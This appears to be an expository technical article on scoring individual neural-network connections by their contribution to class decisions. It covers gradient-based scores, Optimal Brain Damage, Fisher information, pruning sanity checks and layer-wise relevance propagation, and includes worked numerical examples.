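# Attributing Class Decisions to Individual Connections in Deep Neural Networks

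## Connections, class scores and what is being attributed

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one class from a fixed list. The network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers on the connections between those units. Connection attribution tries to score each connection by how much it contributes to a particular class being chosen. For example, a score might measure how much the connection from unit 14 to unit 3 contributes to the answer "boat". Researchers first wanted such scores to find unnecessary connections, and later also to find the connections behind a particular behaviour. There are now several scoring methods, and their results do not always agree, partly because "importance" can mean several things.

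### How a classifier arrives at a class

In a feedforward network signals run from input to output without loops. The output of unit i is its activation, a_i. For an input unit this is simply a number from the data, such as the brightness of one pixel. The connection from unit i to unit j carries the weight w_ji, with the index of the receiving unit first. Unit j multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias b_j:

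z_j = Σ_i w_ji a_i + b_j

The total z_j is the input sum of unit j. Each product w_ji a_i is a message, the signal that one connection carries on one input. A connection of weight 3 from a silent unit (activation 0) carries a message of 0, while a connection of weight 0.5 from a unit with activation 4 carries a message of 2. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) write all the messages between two layers as a matrix, multiplying each column of weights by the activation of the unit it comes from. Unlike the weights, this matrix changes with each input, and they hypothesise that inputs of the same class produce similar patterns in it.

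Unit j then passes its input sum through an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This constant output for negative sums causes much of the difficulty in scoring connections, because when a unit's sum is well below zero, a small change in its inputs does not change its output.

ReLU also rules out the most obvious score, the size of the weight itself. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains that the network computes exactly the same function if all of a hidden unit's incoming weights and its bias are multiplied by 10 and all its outgoing weights are divided by 10. This rescaling would nevertheless change a ranking of connections by weight size.

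The output layer has one unit per class and applies no ReLU. Its input sums are the class logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10 (about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09). A connection that raises every logit by the same amount therefore does not affect the decision, even if it adds a lot to the logit of the class in question. This is why many studies measure a connection's effect on the difference between two logits instead of on a single logit.

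Training uses a loss to compare the probabilities with the correct label. The standard loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p_c, where c is the correct class. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) describes it along with ReLU and softmax. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the correct class is the one with probability 0.67, and 2.41 if it is the one with probability 0.09. The gradient of the loss consists of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. Each derivative, ∂L/∂w_ji, is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single pass from the output back to the input.

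One more quantity comes from information theory. Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over the classes:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is 0 when one class has the whole share and log n when n classes have equal shares, which for ten classes is 2.30 with natural logarithms. The shares can be of quantities other than predicted probability. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) apply entropy to the signals at a single connection. These signals may come mostly from examples of one class or from examples of many.

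### Weights, connections and edges

In a fully connected layer, each connection has its own weight, so a score for the connection is also a score for the weight. In convolutional networks, the classic design for images, many connections share the same weight, because the network applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes LeNet-5, a character recogniser whose first layer has six filters. Each filter has 25 weights and a bias, so the layer has 156 parameters. Each filter is applied at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, which gives the layer 122,304 connections. The whole network has 345,308 connections but only 60,000 trainable parameters.

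When a network reuses its weights, the question "How much does this connection matter?" is ambiguous. It could refer to a filter's top-left weight, whose effect combines 784 uses, or to the single use of that weight at the place where a pen stroke ends. Only the weight can be edited, and changing it changes all 784 uses. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* formalizes this distinction with a map from connections to parameters. The map is one-to-one in a fully connected network, but many-to-one in convolutional networks, which reuse weights across positions, and in recurrent networks, which reuse them at each time step.

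In language models, a connection can also be a much larger object, a link between whole components. Most language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token, so each token in the vocabulary acts as a class. A transformer's main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, small feedforward networks that work on each position separately. All of them read from and add to a shared channel, the residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and a node's dependence on an earlier node's output as an edge. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also counts the input embeddings and the output logits as nodes.

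An edge of this kind carries a whole vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, and depends on many weights. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts on the order of 10,000 such edges in GPT-2 small, which has some 124 million weights. In place of classes, these studies typically compare a correct token with an incorrect one, and the quantity to explain is the difference between their logits. Weight sharing is a complication here too, because a head applies the same weights at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) therefore counts one head at two token positions as two nodes, each with its own edges.

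The vocabulary varies across the literature. Hakemi and colleagues use "edge" for a single connection. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) in effect do the same in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They train transformers with most weights forced to zero and define an edge as one nonzero entry in a weight matrix. One of their models has to close a string of Python code with either a single or a double quotation mark, and its circuit for the task (the part of the network that does this) has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which means 9 weights. Nine edges between attention heads would make a far larger circuit. It is safer to keep "connection" for the link that carries one weight and "edge" for the link between components.

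A score that works well for edges may not work well for connections, because an edge can be vital to a task even when none of the weights behind it matters much alone. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* objects that methods for finding circuits typically work on coarse parts, such as heads and MLP blocks, and so miss finer structure.

### One input, one class, the whole model

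When a network labels a photograph of a gull "waterbird", one can ask why this photograph got that label, what the network relies on for waterbirds in general, or what it relies on across all its classes. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) calculates a score for a single parameter at each of these levels. The score for one input is the base-2 logarithm of the class odds, p/(1 − p), with the parameter's contribution, minus the same logarithm without it. If the probability is 0.9 with the parameter and 0.5 without, the odds are 9 and 1, and the score is log₂ 9, about 3.2. A negative score means that the parameter counted as evidence against the class. The class-level score is the average absolute score over more than 500 test inputs, and the score for the whole task is the average of the class-level scores.

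Both steps lose information. A parameter that scores +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half gets a class-level score of 3, the same as one that scores +3 on every input. When scores are averaged over ten classes, a parameter that scores 10 for one class and 0 for the other nine gets the same average as one that scores 1 for each. This difference matters to anyone who wants to change how the network treats a single class.

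Some scores do not depend on the individual input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the connection weights method, which needs no data. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input variable to a class and adds up the products. Multiplying the result by an example's input values makes it specific to that example. However, the method ignores biases and activation functions, so it describes a linear network with the same weights rather than the original network.

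A score can be specific to an input without being specific to a class. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) contrasts a unit's activation, which is the same number for every class, with relevance scores, which divide up a class's output backward through the network and give the unit a separate number for each class. Activation shows what the unit detects, while class-specific relevance also reflects how later layers use it. Deep inside a network, the message w_ji a_i is likewise the same number for boats as for cars. It is a contribution to one particular class only in the last layer, where unit j is itself a class output.

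The choice of examples matters as much as the attribution formula. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out that a circuit describes what weights do for one task on one set of inputs, while the same weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. To study what a weight does in the model as a whole, they set one weight at a time to zero and record where in a large body of text the predictions change. A high score for a class does not by itself show that the connection is dedicated to that class.

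### Why score connections and not pixels

The best-known form of attribution scores the input. In an example from *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a network classifies an image as "boat", and each pixel receives a relevance score. The scores form a heatmap over the image. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this feature attribution and distinguish it from component attribution, which scores internal parts of the model. They argue that both use the same techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations). If so, known weaknesses of heatmap methods are likely to reappear in connection scores.

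Heatmaps score pixels, whereas connection attribution scores weights. An object such as a boat appears in different places in different images, so heatmaps averaged over a class tend to blur. A weight has the same value for every image, which makes its average score over a class easier to interpret, at least as long as the connection does the same job each time. Engineers can also change a weight. Heatmaps are easier to read, however. Anyone can see whether a heatmap highlights the boat's hull or the water, but a high score on the connection from unit 14 to unit 3 means little until somebody works out what unit 14 responds to.

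In the context of heatmaps, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes what makes an image more or less a car, which a gradient shows, from the more basic question of what makes it a car. The same distinction applies to connections. We can ask how much the class output would change if a connection's weight changed slightly, or how much of the present output depends on that connection. The answers can be very different.

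Connection scores are used to correct shortcuts and to prune networks. A standard test for shortcuts in image classifiers is Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well in training by relying on the background. Hakemi and colleagues look for the connection most responsible for such a shortcut and then change its weight. That connection should matter to the unwanted feature and as little as possible to anything else. Pruning shrinks a network by deleting the weights of the lowest-ranked connections. Hakemi and colleagues trace the practice of ranking connections to an early pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage.

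One score can serve several of these purposes, depending on the examples used to compute it. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, score the weights of language models on a set of reference texts. With general text, the lowest-scoring weights are candidates for deletion. With examples of one task, the highest-scoring weights form a circuit for that task. To correct toxic output, they remove the weights that score much higher on toxic text than on general text.

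Editing a single weight requires more accurate attribution than pruning, because the edit depends entirely on the connection ranked first. Pruning deletes many weights at once and can still work if a fair number of them are misjudged.

### A test case with two units

A very small network is enough to make the scores disagree. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use it to illustrate a weakness in methods that score inputs, and it works equally well with two hidden units, h1 and h2, in place of the inputs. Each of them has a single outgoing connection, of weight −1, to a ReLU unit with bias 1. The ReLU unit connects to the output y, also with weight −1, and y has a bias of 1. Written as one formula,

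y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

Let y be the logit of some class, and let both hidden units be active on the input in question, so that h1 = h2 = 1. Cutting the connection from a hidden unit has the same effect as setting that unit to 0, which leaves four cases:

| h1 | h2 | Input sum of the ReLU unit | Output of the ReLU unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
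| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either hidden unit alone keeps y at 1, but y falls to 0 if both are removed. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation: one signal brings the output to its maximum, and the other adds nothing. A real classifier would saturate in much the same way if it could recognise a boat by either its sail or its hull and the photograph showed both.

The connections from h1 and h2 are interchangeable, so they should get the same score. It seems reasonable for the two scores to add up to 1, because together the connections raise y from 0 to 1. It seems equally reasonable for each score to equal the drop in y when that connection alone is removed, which here is 0. No pair of scores can meet both requirements.

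## Scoring a weight by its gradient

Gradient-based connection scores take the least computation, because one backward pass yields the derivatives for all the weights, while removing connections one at a time requires a separate run of the network for each. Researchers use four main gradient-based scores: sensitivity, gradient times weight, the second-order saliency of Optimal Brain Damage, and diagonal Fisher information. All four extrapolate from the network's behaviour very close to its present weights, so they can be very inaccurate when deleting a connection moves the network far from those weights.

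In the formulas below, R is the quantity to explain. It can be the loss, a class logit, or the difference between two logits.

### Sensitivity and gradient times weight

The sensitivity of a weight is the derivative ∂R/∂w_ji. The weight affects R only through z_j, the input sum of the receiving unit, and z_j changes by a_i for each unit of change in the weight. The chain rule therefore gives

∂R/∂w_ji = a_i · ∂R/∂z_j

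The size of the weight does not appear in this product. A connection of weight 0 carries no signal, but its sensitivity is high if its source unit is active and R depends strongly on the receiving unit. Sensitivity shows which weights would change a class logit most if adjusted slightly, but not how much of the current logit depends on a connection. Some methods for making a network forget a class use sensitivity to choose which weights to change.

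To estimate that, hold all the other weights fixed and write R as a Taylor series around the current value of w_ji:

R(w_ji + Δ) = R(w_ji) + Δ · ∂R/∂w_ji + ½ Δ² · ∂²R/∂w_ji² + …

Deleting the connection means choosing Δ = −w_ji. If we keep only the first-derivative term, the effect of the connection is

R(w_ji) − R(0) ≈ w_ji · ∂R/∂w_ji

The right-hand side is gradient times weight. When R is a class logit, a positive score means the connection supports the class. When R is the loss, a positive score means the network would do better without the connection.

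Pruning methods have used this product since 1989. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues call its variants "synaptic saliency" in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020). Skeletonization, one of the first pruning methods, uses the product with a minus sign, SNIP (2019) uses its absolute value, and Taylor-FO (2019) uses its square. The sign may not matter much for pruning, but it matters for explaining a class decision. The absolute value gives the same score to a connection that supports "boat" and to one that counts equally strongly against it.

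In a small example network, two input units with activations 2 and 1 connect to a hidden ReLU unit through weights of 1.5 and −1. The hidden unit has a bias of 0.5 and connects to the "boat" logit with a weight of 2. Its input sum z is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the logit is 2 × 2.5 = 5. A small increase in z raises the logit by twice as much, so ∂R/∂z = 2. The sensitivities of the two incoming weights are then 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 2 = 2, and their gradient-times-weight scores are 1.5 × 4 = 6 and −1 × 2 = −2.

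Deleting the connection of weight −1 raises the logit from 5 to 7, exactly as its score of −2 predicts. Deleting the connection of weight 1.5 lowers the input sum to −0.5. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the logit falls by 5 instead of the predicted 6. In a fully connected ReLU network, a class logit is a piecewise linear function of any single weight, so gradient times weight is exact unless the deletion switches some unit on or off.

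Multiplying both sides of the chain rule by the weight gives an identity that connects scores for weights with scores for signals:

w_ji · ∂R/∂w_ji = (w_ji a_i) · ∂R/∂z_j

The left side is the gradient times the weight, and the right side is the message the connection carries times the derivative of R at the receiving unit. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, derive the identity from SNIP's original definition, which attaches a multiplier of 1 to each connection and measures how fast the loss changes as the multiplier changes. Reducing the weight by 1% is the same operation as reducing the message by 1%, so both give the same score.

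In a convolutional network, the right-hand side becomes a sum over all the uses of a weight. For a filter weight in the first layer of LeNet-5, that sum has 784 products. Positive products at some positions can cancel negative ones at others, so a weight with a score near 0 may still have a large effect at individual positions.

### Curvature and Fisher information

Signed first-order scores run into trouble at the end of training. Training pushes the weights towards a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is close to zero for every weight. Averaged over the training set, gradient times weight for the loss is then close to zero too, however important the weight may be. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed Optimal Brain Damage in 1989 for networks in this state. They drop the first-order term of the Taylor series and keep the second-order one, which gives the saliency

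s_ji = ½ · ∂²L/∂w_ji² · w_ji²

A weight's saliency is the expected rise in the loss after deleting that weight, calculated as half the curvature of the loss times the squared weight. This formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that terms beyond the second order are negligible. Adding up saliencies to predict the effect of deleting several weights also assumes that the weights do not interact, because the method ignores the mixed derivatives between pairs of weights.

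Diagonal Fisher information avoids second derivatives. For each example it takes the derivative of every class's log probability, squares it, and weights the square by the probability of that class:

F_ji = average over examples of Σ_k p_k (∂ log p_k / ∂w_ji)²

The diagonal Fisher information keeps only the diagonal entries of the full Fisher matrix, each of which concerns a single weight. It squares gradients before averaging them, so gradients of opposite sign on different examples don't cancel. A common shortcut uses only the correct class of each example, which makes the score the average squared gradient of the loss.

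In a fully connected ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, the Fisher information of a weight equals the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. Each logit is piecewise linear in the weight, so all the curvature comes from the softmax. The Optimal Brain Damage saliency therefore equals half the Fisher information times the squared weight. Second-order scores are useless for a class logit in such a network, because the logit has no curvature with respect to a single weight and every connection would score 0.

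The small network above shows how far off scores based on the loss can be. Suppose that there is one other class, whose logit stays at 0, and that "boat" is correct. The probability of "boat" is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. For the connection of weight 1.5, the scores compare as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Rise in loss predicted by gradient times weight | 0.04 |
| Diagonal Fisher information | 0.11 |
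| Optimal Brain Damage saliency | 0.12 |
| Actual rise in loss after deletion | 0.69 |

The first-order and second-order terms together predict a rise of 0.16, less than a quarter of the actual rise. The loss is almost flat when the network is confident, so scores taken from it are small on the examples the network classifies best. The shortcut version of the Fisher information shrinks most, to only 0.0007 here. Scores for the logit itself do not have this problem because they do not involve the softmax.

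### The rescaling test

The rescaling of a ReLU unit that rules out weight size as a score (incoming weights and bias times k, outgoing weights divided by k) can also test other scores. If a score measures what a connection contributes to a class, it should give the same result before and after the rescaling. With k = 10, the small network gives these values for the "boat" logit:

| Connection | Weight | Sensitivity | Gradient times weight | Weight, rescaled | Sensitivity, rescaled | Gradient times weight, rescaled |
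|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input to hidden unit | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Second input to hidden unit | −1 | 2 | −2 | −10 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Hidden unit to "boat" | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 25 | 5 |

Sensitivity fails the test because rescaling changes which connection ranks highest. The connection from the first input has the highest sensitivity in the original network, but after rescaling, the outgoing connection is more than sixty times as sensitive. Rescaling does not change gradient times weight. An incoming weight that is k times larger has to move k times as far to have the same effect, so its derivative is k times smaller and the product stays the same. The product also stays the same for an outgoing weight, which becomes k times smaller while its derivative becomes k times larger.

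Optimal Brain Damage also passes, because the curvature shrinks by k² while the squared weight grows by k². Fisher information fails on its own but passes once it is multiplied by the squared weight. Rescaling a unit changes the sensitivities of all its incoming weights by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Comparing sensitivities between units or layers is riskier, because the result depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

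### Conservation of gradient times weight

The rescaling argument also implies the stronger result that gradient times weight, summed over a unit's incoming weights and bias, equals the same sum over its outgoing weights. R does not change as k varies, so its derivative with respect to k is zero, and at k = 1 that derivative is the first sum minus the second. In the small network, the incoming weights score 6 and −2 and the bias scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. Their total of 5 matches the score of the outgoing connection.

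Tanaka and colleagues prove this for every hidden unit of a feedforward network if the activation functions are continuous and satisfy φ(z) = φ′(z) · z. Linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU units meet this condition (leaky ReLU shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero), but sigmoid and tanh units do not. The result holds at any point in training and for any R computed from the outputs.

A second theorem extends the result to the whole network. For any minimal set of parameters that separates the inputs from the outputs, the scores add up to Σ_k y_k · ∂R/∂y_k, where the y_k are the network's outputs. If R is a single class logit, the total is that logit. In a network with biases, the set consists of one layer's weights and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Gradient times weight thus divides the class logit among a layer's connections and these biases.

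Many image classifiers don't meet these conditions because they use batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of a unit's input sums over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by the same factor then has no effect, so the scores of those weights must add up to zero, as Tanaka and colleagues show. Taking absolute values also breaks the exact law. In the small network, the incoming scores and the bias would add up to 9 instead of 5.

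Because scores are conserved, every layer of a fully connected network without biases has the same total score, so the average score per weight is inversely proportional to the number of weights. The average in a layer of 10,000 weights is one hundredth of the average in a layer of 100 weights, whatever the two layers do. Tanaka and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-19, a convolutional network, when they scored it with SNIP and with GraSP, a method that scores weights by their effect on the size of the gradient. Pruning the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network removed the most from the largest layers. Under strong compression, it removed an entire layer, which made the network untrainable. A low score in a large layer is therefore weak evidence that the connection is unimportant.

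Their own method, SynFlow, prunes in 100 rounds and recalculates the scores after each one. As a layer shrinks, its remaining weights score higher, which protects the layer from being pruned away entirely. SynFlow replaces all weights with their absolute values, feeds in an input of ones, and takes the sum of the outputs as R. Because the scores use no data and combine all the classes, they don't show how much a weight matters to any one class.

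### Zero scores on the two-unit case

The network with two interchangeable hidden units computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2). With h1 = h2 = 1, the ReLU unit's input sum z is −1. A small change in either incoming weight leaves z negative and the unit's output at 0, so ∂y/∂z is zero. Sensitivity and gradient times weight are therefore zero for both connections, although each carries a message of −1. The second derivative is also zero. If y feeds into a softmax, the gradient and curvature of the loss with respect to these weights are zero, and so are the Fisher information and the Optimal Brain Damage saliency.

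These scores are correct for single deletions, but they do not show the effect of deleting both connections. Checking conservation does not reveal that effect either, because the scores in the network still add up to the logit of 1, with all of it assigned to the output bias.

The scores can drop to 0 even as the evidence for the class gets stronger. With h1 = h2 = 0.4, the ReLU unit has an input sum of 0.2 and is active, y is 0.8, and each connection scores 0.4. When both signals are 1, y is 1 but both scores are 0. Averaging over many examples recovers some of the lost credit if the unit is active on some of them. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs, is a more systematic remedy and belongs with the methods that remove or replace signals.

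### Shuffling the chosen connections

Pruning experiments can directly test whether a score identifies particular connections. A pruning method produces a mask, a list of which weights to keep. Randomly shuffling the mask within each layer keeps the same number of weights in that layer but changes which ones. If the shuffled network trains to the same accuracy, the scores were useful only for deciding how many weights to keep in each layer.

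Frankle and colleagues ran this control on four methods that prune a network before training: SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and pruning by weight size. They used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet and, in a smaller set of tests, ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They focused on sparsities at which pruning by weight size after training does not reduce accuracy, up to 73.8% of the weights removed in ResNet-20 and 96.5% in ResNet-18. All four methods did as well or better after shuffling. Drawing new starting values for the surviving weights made no difference.

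The proportion of weights kept in each layer was itself valuable. On ResNet-18, SNIP kept full accuracy until it had removed 89.3% of the weights, while random pruning across the whole network kept it only up to 20%. This also makes another test harder to interpret, in which the highest-scoring weights were removed and the lowest kept. Accuracy fell for SNIP, SynFlow and weight size, as it should if the scores are meaningful, but reversing the scores also changes how much of each layer remains. For GraSP, reversing the scores had no effect on accuracy.

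Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently reached the same result with VGG19 and ResNet32 on CIFAR-10. They tested SNIP, GraSP and the original lottery ticket method, which trains a network, keeps its largest weights and returns them to their starting values. Shuffling within layers did not lower accuracy. They also computed the masks from images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data, and accuracy again did not fall. This second control is more damaging for class attribution, because random labels contain no information about classes.

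They went on to dispense with scores altogether. Their "random tickets" use a simple formula that keeps a smaller fraction of the weights in deeper layers, and pick the weights within each layer at random. The full ResNet32 reached 94.62% on CIFAR-10, and the pruned versions reached these accuracies:

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
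| GraSP | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
| Lottery ticket | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Random tickets | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |

Shuffling may do so little harm because it leaves each layer with nearly the same mix of weight values. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) compared the distributions of the surviving weights using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. For SNIP on ResNet-20, the average distance from the original mask was 0.015 after shuffling within layers and 0.048 for random pruning across the network. Singh and Liu offer this as only a partial explanation, and similar distributions do not guarantee similar accuracy.

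Tanaka and colleagues replied that the result does not undermine SynFlow, because its purpose is to determine how much of each layer can safely be pruned. They also mentioned unpublished experiments in which shuffling seemed to do more harm in fully connected networks. Their reply is a reasonable defense of SynFlow as a pruning method, but not as an attribution method, which has to distinguish between individual weights within a layer.

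The finding can't be generalized to all gradient scores. Before training, no connection has learned to contribute to any class, so a score has little to detect. When Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for a while before pruning them, SNIP, SynFlow and weight size all gave better accuracy, and shuffling became increasingly harmful. Pruning by weight size after training was sensitive to shuffling throughout. Su and colleagues found a similar contrast with a method that prunes a trained ResNet32 by weight size and continues from the learned values. With 90% of the weights removed, it reached 94.14% accuracy, but only 92.38% when they shuffled the values among the surviving connections.

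Optimal Brain Damage did about as well as this method in their comparison, scoring 94.17% at the same sparsity. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the result depended on which individual weights Optimal Brain Damage chose.

### Choosing connections together

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, attribute the poor results of early pruning largely to the first-order approximation. Each score estimates the effect of deleting one weight while all the others stay in place, but pruning deletes most of them at once. On an untrained VGG-16, the masks from SNIP and GraSP often did worse than masks based on weight size, even on the measures that SNIP and GraSP try to optimize, especially when few weights remained.

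The paper's alternative, Concrete Ticket Search, learns the whole mask at once. It trains the network briefly, freezes the weights and gives each weight a probability of being kept. It then repeatedly samples approximate masks, runs the masked network, and adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent. In the most successful version, the aim is to match the full network's output probabilities while reaching the desired sparsity. The final mask keeps the weights with the highest probabilities.

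These masks did better than their shuffled versions on both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, including in a variant that prunes before any training. The proportion of weights kept in each layer was similar to that of other methods, so the advantage probably comes from the choice of individual weights. With only 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, the method reached 80.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.18% for SynFlow, 67.73% for SNIP and 62.59% for GraSP. Part of this gap may come from the brief training, which the other three methods did not use. The advantage was smaller when more weights remained.

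Concrete Ticket Search therefore shows that individual connections can matter early in training, but it does not support using gradient times weight to find them. Its probabilities also don't measure how much a connection contributes to a class, because they depend on how many other weights the mask can keep, and a connection may get a low probability simply because another one has the same effect.

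How much the choice of connections matters also seems to depend on the architecture. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied ordinary networks alongside Bayesian ones, in which each weight is a probability distribution. They trained on CIFAR-10, removed a fifth of the weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeated the cycle until about 1.2% remained. On ResNet18 and VGG11, masks shuffled within layers performed nearly as well as the originals. On ViT-tiny, a small transformer for images, they performed much worse, and so did the original masks with new starting weights. The study scored weights by size, or by size relative to uncertainty, so its results concern the shuffling control more than gradient scores. They suggest that findings from convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers.

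### Gradient times weight for a single class

The pruning studies judge scores by overall accuracy. Janik and Byra (2026), in *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification*, apply the absolute value of gradient times weight to one class at a time, in a method called Grad-CAG. For class c, the score of a weight φ_j is

S_j = |φ_j · ∂z_c/∂φ_j|

Janik and Byra store each image as a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A separate transformer reads the weights of this network and assigns the image to a class. Grad-CAG uses the familiar formula to rank the small network's weights, which are the classifier's input rather than its own weights. The result is therefore closer to a heatmap over pixels than to a ranking of the connections that make the decision.

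The tests used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Deleting the highest-scoring weights quickly ruined the reconstructed image. Once more than about 40% of the weights were gone, deleting the lowest-scoring ones did less damage than deleting the smallest ones. Another test turned the scores into heatmaps by comparing each image before and after deleting 60% of the weights. The brightest point fell on the object in 35% of 200 hand-outlined images, compared with 22% for deletion by weight size and 15% for random deletion. The scores carry some information about where the object is, but none of these tests deletes a connection in the classifier.

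## Scoring a connection by the signal it carries

Gradient scores measure how a class logit would respond to a small change in a connection. Signal-based scores divide the logit the network produced among the connections that carried signals to it. The main method of this kind, layer-wise relevance propagation, uses both the weights and the activations on a given input, while an older method uses only the weights.

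### Multiplying weights along paths

The connection weights method gives the class to be explained a value of 1 and works backward. The value of each unit is the sum, over its outgoing connections, of the weight times the value of the receiving unit:

C_i = Σ_j w_ji C_j

Each term w_ji C_j is a score for one connection. At the input layer, C_i equals the sum over all paths from input i to the class.

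*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested the method on simulated data where the true importance of each input variable was known. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, which ecologists used most at the time, did worst. These rankings measured the importance of input variables over a whole dataset. For a single example, the method can get even the sign of a contribution wrong.

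In the small "boat" network from the discussion of gradients, input activations of 2 and 1 feed a hidden unit through weights of 1.5 and −1. The unit has a bias of 0.5 and connects to the logit with a weight of 2, which gives a logit of 5. We can add a second hidden unit with incoming weights of −2 and 1, no bias, and a weight of 3 to the logit. Its input sum is −4 + 1 = −3, so its ReLU outputs 0 and the logit stays at 5.

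The connection weights method still counts the paths through the silent unit. It gives the first input a score of 1.5 × 2 + (−2) × 3 = −3 and the second a score of −1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 1. Both signs are wrong, because raising the first input by 1 raises the logit by 3, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 2. Multiplying the scores by the input values gives −6 and 1, which add up to −5, but the logit is 5. Even without the silent unit, the total would be 4, because the method leaves out the 1 that the bias contributes.

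### Passing relevance backward

In 2015 Bach, Binder and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a rule that takes activations into account. The class unit starts with a relevance equal to its logit. Each unit j then passes its relevance R_j back to the units that feed it, in proportion to their messages:

R_i←j = (w_ji a_i / z_j) · R_j

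The quantity R_i←j is the relevance of the connection from i to j. The relevance of unit i is the sum over its outgoing connections, R_i = Σ_j R_i←j, and this total is passed further back in the same way. Bach and colleagues wanted scores for pixels, so they used the connection scores only as an intermediate step.

Consider a network without biases, again with input activations of 2 and 1. Hidden unit A has incoming weights of 1.5 and −1, so its input sum is 2. Hidden unit B has incoming weights of −0.5 and 3, and its input sum is also 2. The weights from A and B are 2 and 1 for "boat", and 1 and 1.5 for "car", which gives logits of 6 and 5. To explain "boat", A receives a relevance of 4 and B receives 2. To explain "car", they receive 2 and 3. The connections from the inputs then score as follows:

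| Connection | Message | Share of the unit's relevance | Relevance for "boat" | Relevance for "car" | "Boat" minus "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Second input to A | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| First input to B | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second input to B | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4 | | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The relevance in each layer adds up to the logit, as it should. A connection's relevance differs between the classes because A matters more to "boat" and B more to "car".

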